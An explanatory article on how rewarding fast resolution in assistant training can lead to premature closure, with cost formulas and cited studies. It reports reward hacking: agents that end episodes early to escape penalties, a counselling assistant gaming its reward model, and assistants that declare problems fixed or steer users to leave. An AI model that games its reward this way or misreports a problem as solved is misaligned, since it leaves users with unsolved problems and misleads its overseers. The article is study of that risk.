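# Rewarding fast resolution and the risk of premature closure in conversational assistants

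## What is rewarding fast resolution, and what is premature closure?

Conversational assistants are programs that answer people in ordinary language. Companies use them for customer support, tutoring, software help and general questions. Most run on large language models, which learn to write by predicting text and then go through further training that shapes their behaviour. Some of that training covers whole conversations, and developers can reward fast resolution by giving the assistant a higher score when the user reaches their goal in fewer exchanges. The concern is that the assistant may learn to end conversations before the problem is solved, because a quick ending and a quick solution can look the same in the record.

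Suppose a customer tells an internet provider's assistant that their home connection drops every evening. The assistant tells them to restart the router and install a pending software update. A few minutes later the customer writes that the connection is back and says thanks, and the assistant wishes them a good evening. The conversation ends after two turns (a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply). If the old software caused the drops, the customer has had excellent service. But the cause could instead be a loose cable joint outside the house that loses contact when the air cools. The conversation would then be the same word for word up to the goodbye, but the restart would restore the connection for only an hour.

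Suppose each conversation earns one point for a solved problem and loses a tenth of a point for each turn. A scorer with only the transcript would give both 0.8. An assistant that first asked whether the drops began with the cold weather would have found the loose joint but earned 0.7.

### Training over whole conversations

In reinforcement learning, the assistant tries out replies and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the result. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The assistant's policy is its learned way of choosing the next message or action, given the conversation so far. In a long-established form of this training, the reward covers one reply at a time. Human raters compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant learns to write replies that this model scores highly.

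In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding a model reply by reply gives it little incentive to ask a clarifying question about what the user needs before answering. In their example, a user wants an engaging article. A model rewarded this way will draft a conclusion straight away, and the conclusion may not fit the rest. Asking whether to keep the tone of the introduction would serve the article better, but the benefit appears only some messages later. Wu and colleagues therefore score a reply by simulating several continuations of the conversation and averaging the rewards those continuations earn.

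The unit of training can also be the episode, meaning one whole conversation. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, list resolving a support issue as a goal whose success often becomes clear only after the conversation has ended. In their basic formulation, the reward is zero until an outcome occurs, which ends the episode. A question in the second turn therefore receives no reward of its own and is valuable only if it makes a good outcome more likely.

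Developers often use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, because real people are too slow and expensive for many thousands of practice conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, give the simulator a goal, such as getting a text rewritten concisely, and withhold it from the assistant. The conversation ends when the simulator produces an end marker or after five turns, a limit that covers 91 percent of the real chats in their data. Two language models that are shown the user's goal then read the whole conversation and each score it from 0 to 10. The average of the two scores is the reward.

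Those two models act as the judge, which is whatever determines whether an episode succeeded. A judge can also be a person, a fixed rule, or the fact that the user stopped writing.

Suh and colleagues train on these scores with GRPO, a method that rates each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. *MIMESIS* (2026), which also covers training with simulated users, describes how this applies to dialogue. For each task, the procedure samples a group of complete conversations, compares their rewards, and strengthens or weakens the assistant's replies accordingly. The user's messages serve only as context because the aim is to train the assistant.

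How well the result transfers depends heavily on the simulator. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant against a model instructed to act like a user, and another against a model that had learned from real users' messages. They then had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51 percent of its comparisons with the original, untrained version, which is no measurable gain, while the one trained with the learned model won 58 percent. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and orderly, whereas real users skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get annoyed. The study did not look at early endings, but the simulator also determines when the conversation ends, so one that thanks the assistant too readily would reward weak fixes.

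### How designers reward speed, and why

The most direct way to reward speed is a per-turn penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each turn used. If S is success (1 or 0), c is the penalty and T is the number of turns, the episode's reward is S − cT. This formula gave the router conversations their 0.8. Another way is a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the reward once for each turn of delay. Jiang and colleagues set theirs at 0.9 so that the agent would reach good outcomes efficiently. With this factor, a success in the third turn keeps 81 percent of its reward, and one in the eighth keeps 48 percent.

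Wu and colleagues charge for length in tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Their reward for a conversation is

task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + rating for engagement,

where λ sets how heavily length counts and the penalty can never exceed 1. Even a plain limit on turns exerts some pressure, since an assistant that is still asking questions in turn five of five has no room left to answer. And under GRPO a small charge can matter more than its size suggests. If the judge passes every conversation in a group, and the reward for success is the same in each, the charge is all that separates them.

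Designers have good reasons to reward fast resolution, most obviously that it saves users time. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with an assistant, and those who worked with the *COLLABLLM* model spent 10.4 percent less time and reported 17.6 percent higher satisfaction. In the study's simulated mathematics conversations, the best version of the model used about 1,000 fewer tokens per conversation than the model it started from, and accuracy rose from 11 to 16.5 percent. Jiang and colleagues also found that shorter conversations can be better ones. In their six negotiation games, conversations became shorter and the final deals improved, even without counting the bonus for speed. The software in those games checked that both sides had accepted a valid deal before it gave any reward, so the agent could not earn one by merely announcing a deal. The result is less reassuring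 for customer support, where chats seldom have such a check.

Another reason to reward fast resolution is running cost, since every reply uses computing power and each new turn adds to the history the model must process. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists generating text among the side effects an assistant should keep small, because it may use up the user's time and money.

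The opposite incentive, rewarding long sessions, may produce an assistant that keeps people talking. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success and adds, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should act, similarly says that products built to hold attention can fail the long-term interests of the people who use them. Neither document describes a reward for few turns, and refusing to reward long sessions is not the same as rewarding short ones. OpenAI also writes that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. For a support service, a return can instead be a sign of failure, because a customer who comes back the next day may have the same fault.

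### Premature closure and its three forms

The term premature closure comes from medicine, where it describes a clinician who settles on a diagnosis before checking it properly. For an assistant, it means ending the inquiry or committing to an answer when getting more information would have been worth the user's time and effort. It takes three forms, which need different tests.

An assistant may write that a fault is fixed, or mark the case as resolved, without knowing whether the problem is solved. The nearest term in research on AI agents is "premature termination", which *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines as stopping before the agent has met the required end conditions. That definition works well when someone has written the conditions down, as with code that must pass certain tests. Nobody has written them down in the router conversation. The customer wants a connection that holds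 every evening, and the transcript contains one message saying that it works now.

An assistant may also steer the user toward ending the conversation, without saying anything false. It might suggest trying the fix overnight and writing again if needed, or word its reply as a farewell while the user still has doubts. This is rewarded most when the user's silence is counted as success, since a user who gives up is as silent as a satisfied one. Some nudges toward an ending are harmless or even kind. In August 2025 OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, which respond to the length of the session and make no claim about the user's problem. But the example OpenAI published has only two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so a user who wants to stop but wasn't helped has no button to click. Clicks on "This was helpful" would therefore be a poor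 measure of success.

An assistant can also cut its questions or its search short. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,500 complaint scenarios for airlines, hotels, shops and similar businesses, in which a simulated customer reveals the full story gradually, depending on how the agent responds. The agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint. They did substantially better when they had all the customer's information from the start, which suggests that gathering information is a main weakness. An early offer of money is also partly steering, because it invites the customer to settle.

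Judging by their figures, training a model on customer agreement alone would favour worse service. In the retail scenarios, Qwen3-32B got customers to agree to a resolution in 94 percent of cases, against 86 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But Qwen3-32B scored lower for the quality of its handling (3.30 against 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5) and gave away about 60 percent more in goodwill payments.

Assistants can also stop asking questions too soon outside commerce. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) compared how chatbots and clinicians handle strains in the relationship with a client. Experts complained most often that the chatbots moved too quickly from acknowledging the strain to offering solutions. The chatbots also tended to assume what the client felt instead of asking.

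A short reply is not necessarily premature. Reply length and number of turns are separate quantities, and reducing one can increase the other. A one-line question adds a turn, while a page listing six possible fixes may save several, so penalizing each turn could make replies longer. The token penalty used by Wu and colleagues discourages both long replies and extra turns.

Stopping early is also often right, and the phrase "worth its cost to the user" allows for this. When a wrong guess would do little harm and the user can easily correct it, guessing is better than asking. The 2025 *Model Spec* gives similar advice. When the user's intent is unclear, the assistant should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. When it is in doubt about an action that could have serious consequences, it should lean toward asking first. The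 theory of stopping covers how to calculate how likely and how serious an error must be to justify a question.

One bad outcome therefore does not prove premature closure. Suppose that a loose cable joint causes one evening fault in two hundred and that old software causes nearly all the others. Then suggesting the update first is sensible, and the customer with the loose joint was unlucky. That customer's case is a false closure, because the problem is recorded as solved but persists. Suppose instead that cables cause a third of such faults. Then the missing question was probably worth an extra turn in both conversations, and the assistant that happened to be right about the software also closed prematurely. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how often each cause occurs and what happened to the customers afterwards, which cannot be learned from a single transcript.

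### Asking too much

The opposite error is to go on asking when the answers no longer matter. When Wu and colleagues simply instructed a model to ask follow-up questions, without any new training, it sometimes asked for clarification that it did not need and disrupted the conversation. The 2025 *Model Spec* warns against "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions", and Anthropic wants Claude to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". (The *Model Spec* wording is that of an older edition: OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new one, organised around five values, in October 2026.)

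Researchers have begun to measure the error. *ClosureBench* (2026) reports a rate of "excessive ask", the share of cases in which the model requests more information when it should say no because a complete source already rules something out. "Closure" in the title refers to the completeness of the source, not to ending a conversation. *Diagnosing with Insights* has a corresponding term for agents, "termination miss", which describes an agent that keeps working after it has produced its final answer.

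Training can make an assistant ask too many questions as well as too few. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a counselling assistant trained with a simulated patient and a reward model that stands in for people's preferences. The assistant learned several tricks for raising its score, including stacking several questions in one message. A penalty for each turn would not discourage this habit and might well encourage it, because five questions in one message use no more turns than one.

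## When does a cost per turn make stopping early the best policy?

Researchers charged dialogue systems for their turns long before there were large language models. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, treat the design of a dialogue system as an optimisation problem. The designer writes down what a conversation costs, and a learning algorithm looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost. In their day-and-month example, a system has to obtain a date from its user. A dialogue costs

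Wi × interactions + We × errors + Wf × missing values.

An interaction is one system action, including the one that closes the dialogue. An error is a wrong value, and a missing value is one the system never obtained. The weights Wi, We and Wf set how much each interaction, error and missing value counts.

The system could close at once, knowing neither the day nor the month, at a cost of Wi + 2Wf. It could ask one open question about the date and then close. If it gets each value wrong with probability p1, that costs 2Wi + 2p1We on average. Or it could ask for the day and the month separately, at an average cost of 3Wi + 2p2We. Specific questions get more predictable answers, so p2 is normally smaller than p1. With We = Wf = 1, p1 = 0.3 and p2 = 0.1, the expected costs are:

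| Policy | Wi = 0.2 | Wi = 1 | Wi = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close at once | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| One open question | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Two specific questions | 0.8 | 3.2 | 6.2 |

The system does best to ask two questions when Wi is below 0.4, one open question when it is between 0.4 and 1.4, and none when it is above 1.4, where closing immediately is best.

The best policy switches abruptly at a Wi of 0.4. If errors in the day and the month are independent, raising Wi from 0.39 to 0.41 lowers the chance of getting the whole date right from 81 percent, with two specific questions, to 49 percent, with the open question. A developer who watched only the average cost would not notice this drop, because both policies cost exactly 1.4 at the switch and the average hardly changes around it.

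As Wi rises, the best policy can go straight from two questions to none. If errors matter four times as much (We = 4), this happens at Wi = 0.6, because asking only the open question has a cost of 2Wi + 2.4, which is always higher than the cost of closing at once.

A cost formula does not have to produce a hasty system. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert also trained an air travel information system with a simulated user. Using a simple cost criterion, the system learned fairly complex behaviour, similar to what several research groups had designed by hand.

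### When one more question pays

A modern assistant seldom closes with nothing. It usually has some answer ready, and the choice is between giving it now and asking something first. Suppose a solved problem earns 1 and each turn costs c. The assistant would be right with probability p if it answered now, and with probability p′ if it asked one more question. The turns already used cost the same either way, and so does the turn that delivers the answer. What remains is p for answering now against p′ − c for asking. The assistant should ask only if

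p′ − p > c.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the assistant is right with probability p = 0.8 if it answers now and p′ = 0.95 if it asks a question first. At a cost of 0.1 per turn, asking has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, compared with 0.80 for answering now, so asking is better. At a cost of 0.2 per turn, the value of asking falls to 0.75, so the best policy is to answer immediately, even though that answer will be wrong one time in five.

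The value of p′ is an average over the replies the user might give, and a question raises it only if some reply would change what the assistant does next. In the router example, a perfect question adds only 0.005 if loose cable joints cause one fault in two hundred, but 0.33 if they cause a third of the faults.

The rule can give the wrong answer because it accounts for only the next question. Suppose an orange light means a line fault on one router and a routine update on another. Knowing only the light's colour or only the router model doesn't help, so each question fails the test alone, but the two answers together may show what is happening. The fuller rule is to ask n questions if together they raise the chance of success by more than n times c.

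In *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Disease Diagnosis via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained agents to ask simulated patients about symptoms and then name a disease. On an artificial set of 90 diseases, a simple agent was right 34 percent of the time after about 2.5 turns, while a more elaborate agent was right 50 percent of the time after about 13 turns. Only about one in ten of the elaborate agent's questions identified a symptom the patient had, so most of them looked wasted when considered individually.

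The longer dialogues gained 16 percentage points over 10.5 extra turns, or about 1.5 points per turn. If a correct diagnosis is worth 1, the hasty agent would score higher at any cost per turn above roughly 0.015. The router example's cost of 0.1 is more than six times that. On a second dataset, drawn from real online consultations about four childhood illnesses, the elaborate agent used 1.7 more turns and gained 1.4 points, which is within the experiment's margin of error. Even a very small cost per turn would make the shorter dialogues score higher there, and that is probably the right ranking.

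A discount factor leads to a similar rule with a different shape. If each turn of delay multiplies the reward by γ, answering now is worth p and asking first is worth γp′. The assistant should ask only if

γp′ > p.

With p = 0.8 and p′ = 0.95 again, asking is worth 0.90 at a discount factor of 0.95, more than the 0.8 from answering immediately. At a factor of 0.8, asking is worth only 0.76, so answering immediately is better. The two options are equal at a factor of about 0.84, so asking would still be better at the factor of 0.9 that Jiang and colleagues used in their negotiation games.

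A turn cost subtracts the same amount however likely success is, while a discount shrinks in proportion to the expected reward, so on hard problems a turn cost can discourage a question that a discount would not. Suppose success is worth 1 and a question would raise the chance of it from 5 to 12 percent. With a turn cost of 0.1, the question isn't worth asking, because it adds only 0.07 to the expected reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth asking, because the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.12, or about 0.11, compared with 0.05 for answering at once.

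A turn cost can even make giving up the best policy. An assistant might solve 30 percent of some class of problems if it works on them for five turns. With a reward of 1 for a solution and a cost of 0.1 per turn, it scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 on average. Ending the conversation in the first turn, with nothing solved, scores −0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of a turn cost, the five-turn attempt is worth about 0.2 and giving up immediately is worth 0. A discount alone therefore never makes giving up the best choice, as long as failure scores zero. If failure scores below zero, the discount creates an incentive to stall, because a later penalty weighs less.

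### Why a flat turn cost changes which policy is best

Designers often add small rewards along the way to help an agent learn, which is called reward shaping. The agent may end up pursuing these added rewards instead of the original goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged, and traced some well-known failures of shaping to other kinds of added reward.

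Their safe kind starts from a potential, which is a number Φ(s) for every state s the agent can be in. In a conversation, the state is everything said and done so far. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Without discounting (γ = 1) this is just the rise or fall in the potential. Over a whole episode the rises and falls cancel, leaving the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every finished conversation has a potential of zero, only the starting value is left, and the agent cannot influence that. Every policy gains or loses the same total, so the best policy stays the best. The same cancellation works with discounting.

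Liao and colleagues used such a potential in their diagnosis agent. Its value is the number of symptoms the patient has confirmed, and it drops to zero when the dialogue ends. If we ignore the discount and count from the first question, an agent that finds two symptoms receives +1 for each and −2 when it names a disease. The early points steer training toward useful questions without rewarding the agent for asking indefinitely.

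A flat cost of c per turn adds up to −cT over a conversation of T turns instead of canceling out, and the assistant's choices determine T. A designer could try to turn this cost into potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy, by letting the potential fall by c each turn. But the potential must return to zero when the conversation ends, so the turn cost is harmless to the best policy only if the last step adds back everything subtracted until then.

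Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any other kind of addition may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change it either.) For example, if the designer knew that every conversation lasted exactly five turns, a penalty per turn would lower every policy's total reward by the same amount and leave the best policy unchanged. But an assistant that can end a conversation early can avoid part of the penalty.

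In the example with p = 0.8 and p′ = 0.95, asking is best when only success counts, but a turn cost of 0.2 makes answering at once better. This change isn't a mistake just because the theorem is about preserving the policy that was best under the original reward. A reward for success alone gives no weight to the user's time. If a turn really costs the user 0.2 of what a solution is worth, answering at once serves that user better, so the cost is part of the goal and should change the policy.

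### How a right charge can go wrong

One way to set c is to measure the value of a solution and the cost of a turn in the same unit. If a solution saves the user 20 minutes of their own effort and a turn takes one minute, c is 1/20, or 0.05. Designers have generally just picked numbers. In the film-booking experiments of *Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Learning from Failures* (2018), a successful booking earned 80 points and each turn subtracted one. Ignoring any penalty for failure, c was 1/80, or 0.0125, so a question had to raise the chance of success by at least 1.25 percentage points to be worth asking.

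Rieser and Lemon (2011) object in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications* that designers often set the reward by hand. They derived theirs from users' ratings. They had 21 people operate a music player by voice and screen in a driving simulator, while six hidden human operators acted as the system. Most of the ratings fell as dialogues grew longer, but collecting more information could make search results more precise, and long on-screen lists distracted people from driving. Rieser and Lemon then trained a policy in simulation to balance these effects. Real users rated it about 10 percent higher than a policy that imitated the average human operator.

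That is decent evidence that turns have a cost, though not that each turn lowers satisfaction by a fixed amount. Some dialogues were presumably long because something had gone wrong, and cutting those short would not have made users more satisfied. The cost also depends on the setting. A driver has more reason to want a quick answer than someone at a desk, but a single value of c gives both the same cost per turn.

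If c is set correctly and the estimate of success is accurate, answering early is the best thing the assistant can do for the user. It becomes premature closure when one of the quantities in the calculation is wrong.

Suppose a turn costs the user 0.05, but the designer sets c to 0.2. With p = 0.8 and p′ = 0.95, the assistant answers at once and the user gets a value of 0.80, when asking one question first would have given them 0.90. The designer's estimate doesn't have to be exact, since any c below 0.15 leads to the right choice in this case. When c is too high, the assistant skips useful questions whose benefit lies between the true cost and c, here between 0.05 and 0.2. If c is below the true cost, the assistant asks questions that bring the user less than they cost.

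Overrating the first answer makes an assistant stop too early, just as setting the cost per turn too high does. Suppose c is correctly set at 0.1, but the assistant puts its chance of being right at 0.9 when it is 0.8. The question then appears to add only 0.05 instead of 0.15. That is less than c, so the assistant skips it. A trained assistant can make this mistake without calculating these figures, because training strengthens quick answers according to how often they succeeded in the practice conversations. If nearly all simulated router faults come from old software, quick answers will do very well in training, and the assistant will keep giving them to customers whose faults have other causes. A judge that accepts wrong answers also inflates the measured success rate of quick answers more than that of careful ones, because quick answers are wrong more often.

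The remaining error concerns harm that comes after the episode. Suppose a wrong answer does the user damage worth h, beyond leaving the problem unsolved. Answering now is then worth p − (1 − p)h, and the same sum with p′ in place of p, less c, gives the value of asking. The assistant should ask only if

(p′ − p)(1 + h) > c.

At a turn cost of 0.2, the question that raises p from 0.8 to 0.95 was not worth asking, but it becomes worth asking once h, the damage from a wrong answer, exceeds a third. If that damage appears only a week later, the episode's reward doesn't include it, and training will favour the quick answer however large h is.

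The same formula shows how likely and how serious an error must be to justify a question. If the question would settle the matter completely, p′ is 1, and asking is justified when the chance of error times (1 + h) exceeds c. At a turn cost of 0.05, an error that only leaves the problem unsolved has to be more than 5 percent likely. For the loose cable joint that causes one fault in two hundred, the question is worth asking only if a wrong fix does damage greater than nine times the value of a solution. A wrong fix to a home connection is unlikely to do that much damage, but a command that deletes files quite possibly could.

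Designers can include part of h in the reward as a penalty for failure. *Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Learning from Failures* cites earlier work by the same researchers in which lowering that penalty led to more risk-seeking behaviour, which is consistent with the formula. The penalty helps only with failures that are detected before the episode ends.

When the user does notice a failure at once, guessing first may beat asking first. Suppose the numbers are the same, with a turn cost of 0.1, and a wrong guess does no lasting damage. The assistant answers immediately and is right 80 percent of the time. Otherwise the user says so, and the assistant asks its question and tries again, which takes two more turns. If it solves 95 percent of problems in the end, guessing first is worth 0.95 minus an average of 0.04 for the extra turns, or 0.91, compared with 0.85 for asking first. This policy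 suits a misunderstood request for a recipe, where the user sees the mistake straight away, but not the router fault, which returns only after the conversation is over.

### Agents that learned to end the episode

Outside dialogue, agents have repeatedly learned to end an episode quickly because doing so minimizes their penalty. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, from the newsletter ChinAI, describes a popular example in which a wolf hunts sheep. The wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 point for running into a rock, which killed it, and lost 0.1 points for each second of delay. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf was running into the rock.

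Crashing immediately is the better choice for a wolf that hunts badly. If a hunt takes 30 seconds, the wolf loses 3 points, and hunting beats an immediate crash only if the wolf catches a sheep more than one time in five. A skilled wolf should hunt, but a wolf that always crashes gets no practice. One of the designers blamed the crashing on too little training, and with more training the wolf did learn to catch sheep. The reward had not changed, so crashing was the best policy only while the wolf hunted badly. The same is true of closing early for an assistant that starts out weak on some kind of problem, whenever closing loses few points and trying to solve the problem loses many.

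Agents have also learned to end episodes early when nobody meant to penalize time. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert while a second program learns to tell the two apart. The agent's reward depends on how well it passes for the expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the second program easily identifies the agent early in training, so a common form of this reward starts out mostly negative. Ending the episode gives zero reward, which is better than more negative reward. They write that agents commonly finished early for this reason instead of trying to imitate the expert. The opposite bias occurs when the reward at each step is always positive, because an agent can then collect more by looping near the goal than by reaching it.

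Their remedy is to learn a reward for the state after the ending too, so that stopping scores well only where the expert would have stopped. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this can fail when a task can end in several ways and only some of them complete it. If much of the reward comes from having ended, the agent may not distinguish between these endings. Support conversations have this problem, since a chat can end because the fault is gone or because the customer has lost patience.

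If a task rewards a quick finish, an agent that would end any episode quickly can also look competent. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes two tasks that expose this bias. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. One task gives a reward of +1 at every step, and the other gives −1. An algorithm biased toward ending early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task, so testers need to run both to detect the bias.

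A constant time penalty can still work well. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robot arms to reach a target using only a reward of −1 at every step. The arms learned more slowly than with a reward for getting closer, but their final policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easier task and twice as fast on the harder one. They also stayed on the target longer, although the −1 reward did not require this.

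In these experiments, the agent could stop the per-step penalty only by bringing the arm to the target and almost to a stop, which ended the episode. If time ran out, the software moved the arm to a new starting position, added a penalty for the reset, and continued the same episode with the same target. In one worked example, an agent runs out of time three times at 100 steps, receives a penalty of 20 for each reset, and then succeeds after 25 steps. Its total is −385, so it gains nothing by failing quickly. An assistant that can end the episode by saying goodbye, however, can stop the penalties without resolving the user's request.

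The untrained policy also had to reach the target often enough by chance. Vasan and colleagues found that the number of these early hits predicted well whether training would work, and they aimed for more than 10 in 20,000 steps. When this condition was met, four kinds of real robot learned to act from camera images within two to three hours.

Some dialogue agents have failed to learn because they had no early successes. In *Efficient Exploration for Dialog Policy Learning with Deep BBQ Networks*, Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016) trained agents to book films for simulated customers, with 50 points for a satisfactory booking and none for failure. Agents that started from scratch learned to predict a value of zero for every action and earned no points. Adding as few as 50 practice dialogues from a crude rule-based program, which succeeded 18 percent of the time, solved the problem by providing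 about ten successes. Without those successes, a penalty per turn would have been the only difference in reward between failed dialogues, and training would have favoured the shortest failure.

Poor learning can also lead to short conversations, even without a penalty per turn. The simple diagnosis agent that Liao and colleagues tested received +1 for the right disease, −1 for a wrong one or for running out of turns, and no reward before the end. In their example, a patient reports a headache and the agent diagnoses concussion in its first turn without asking any questions, but the patient has cerebral edema, a swelling of the brain. The more elaborate agent asks about eight symptoms, finds two that the patient has, and makes the correct diagnosis in the ninth turn.

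The agent that asked more questions also earned a higher average reward on the same set of diseases (0.47 against 0.33), so the hasty agent was not exploiting its reward. Liao and colleagues attribute the problem to the number of actions. The hasty agent had to choose among all the symptoms and diseases at every turn, and training did not find the longer policy that would have earned a higher reward. Their more elaborate agent divides the choice. One part decides which group of diseases to ask about or whether to stop, other parts pick the questions within each group, and a separate classifier names the disease.

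## Do assistants answer too early even when nothing rewards speed?

The simple diagnosis agent of Liao and colleagues named a disease in its first turn, even though no turn penalty pushed it to do so. Large language models also often give a full answer straight away to a vague request, even in tests that don't penalize extra turns and after training that doesn't reward speed. A developer who adds a turn penalty is therefore starting with an assistant that already tends to answer too early, so only the increase in early answers should be attributed to the penalty.

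### One task spread over several messages

The best-known measurements come from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took instructions that models normally receive whole and split them across several messages. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add, in order, that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. An assistant that calculates an answer after the fourth message will get three hours. The correct answer is five, because melting leaves Jay only 12 more snowballs each hour.

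The user simulator, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, has the whole instruction and reveals at most one piece per turn. It picks whichever piece fits the conversation, so a question about melting should bring out the fact about melting. Another component sorts each of the assistant's replies into one of seven types, including clarification, hedging, refusal and answer attempt, and a grader scores the answer attempts. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or when the simulator has nothing left to reveal. The assistant gets the score of its best attempt, so an early wrong answer does not in itself lower the score.

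Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school maths, table captions and document summaries. Models scored on average 39 percent lower when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it complete. When they received all the pieces as a bulleted list in a single message, they kept about 95 percent of their performance with the complete instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

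Much of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues had each model attempt each instruction ten times and compared its good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). The good runs scored only 16 percent lower in split conversations, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100, so a model that could solve a problem in one conversation often failed in another.

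They then grouped the conversations by when the assistant first attempted an answer. In four of the six tasks, the models usually did so in the first turn, which left too little variation to study. In code and maths, later first attempts went with much higher scores:

| First answer attempt | Average score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
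| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

A few models broke the pattern and scored lower when they first answered in the last fifth than in the fourth. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 66.4 to 50.2, and the small model OLMo-2 from 47.3 to 26.4.

The models chose when to answer, so the early and late groups may contain different problems. If they do, the table overstates what waiting would achieve. The stopping rule may also add to the overstatement, because a conversation ends once an attempt is correct. If the grouping uses each attempt's position among the turns that actually took place, a correct first attempt counts as late, even if it came in the second turn. The early groups would then contain only conversations that began with a wrong answer.

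### Later models on the same kind of test

Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran five models on 627 of the split instructions and graded only the final reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores were lower than on the complete instructions by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for the older GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Newer models lost somewhat less, but a high score on complete instructions does not guarantee a small loss, since Grok 4.5 scored highest on them and still lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that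 the loss also persists in systems that look up documents before they answer.

A final score doesn't show when a model first answered, so these results provide weaker evidence about early answering than the original study did. They also come from conversations in which the user eventually supplies all the information, whatever the assistant does. Real users often don't, and a support customer may leave after receiving a plausible fix.

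*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and lets them decide when to stop. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. In each turn it can question a simulated patient, request an examination or test, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the encounter. It has up to 50 turns, with no penalty for using them. Every model was less accurate than when it received the full case at the start, and accuracy was higher when the questions were better targeted. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that gathering information is the main weakness, since the same models reason well once they have the evidence. Some of the lost accuracy may come from stopping too soon, but a model can also use many turns on questions that don't separate one disease from another.

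### How much damage the early answer does

Laban and colleagues favour the explanation that a model answering early guesses at whatever the user has not yet mentioned, then fails to drop those guesses when the user supplies the facts. Its successive attempts also grow longer. Correct programs written in split conversations were on average 27 percent longer than correct programs written from the complete instruction, which suggests that they contained leftover material from earlier versions.

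*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this on 48 of the split maths problems by removing the assistant's earlier replies and keeping the user's messages. Each reply had to end with either a final number or a statement that the model needed more information. GPT-4o-mini solved 90 percent of the problems when it saw only the user's messages, but 69 percent when it also saw its own earlier replies. Llama-4 Scout dropped from 96 to 85 percent, which could be chance in a sample this small. Mistral-7B dropped from 35 to 6 percent, but it tended to make the opposite mistake to answering too early. After writing several times that it needed more information, it often wrote so again when it had everything.

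Li and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger scale, using 2,973 finished conversations. They replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of only about a seventh of the average loss in their five models. Among tasks with a plain right or wrong answer, the change corrected 51 percent of the failures but made 15 percent of the successes fail. Deleting all the earlier replies evidently removes useful work as well as bad guesses.

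So early answers cause some of the loss, probably a good deal of it in maths, but not all of it. Some also seems to come from spreading the facts over several messages. Laban and colleagues saw results improve by 15 to 20 percent when the simulated user repeated all earlier information in every new message.

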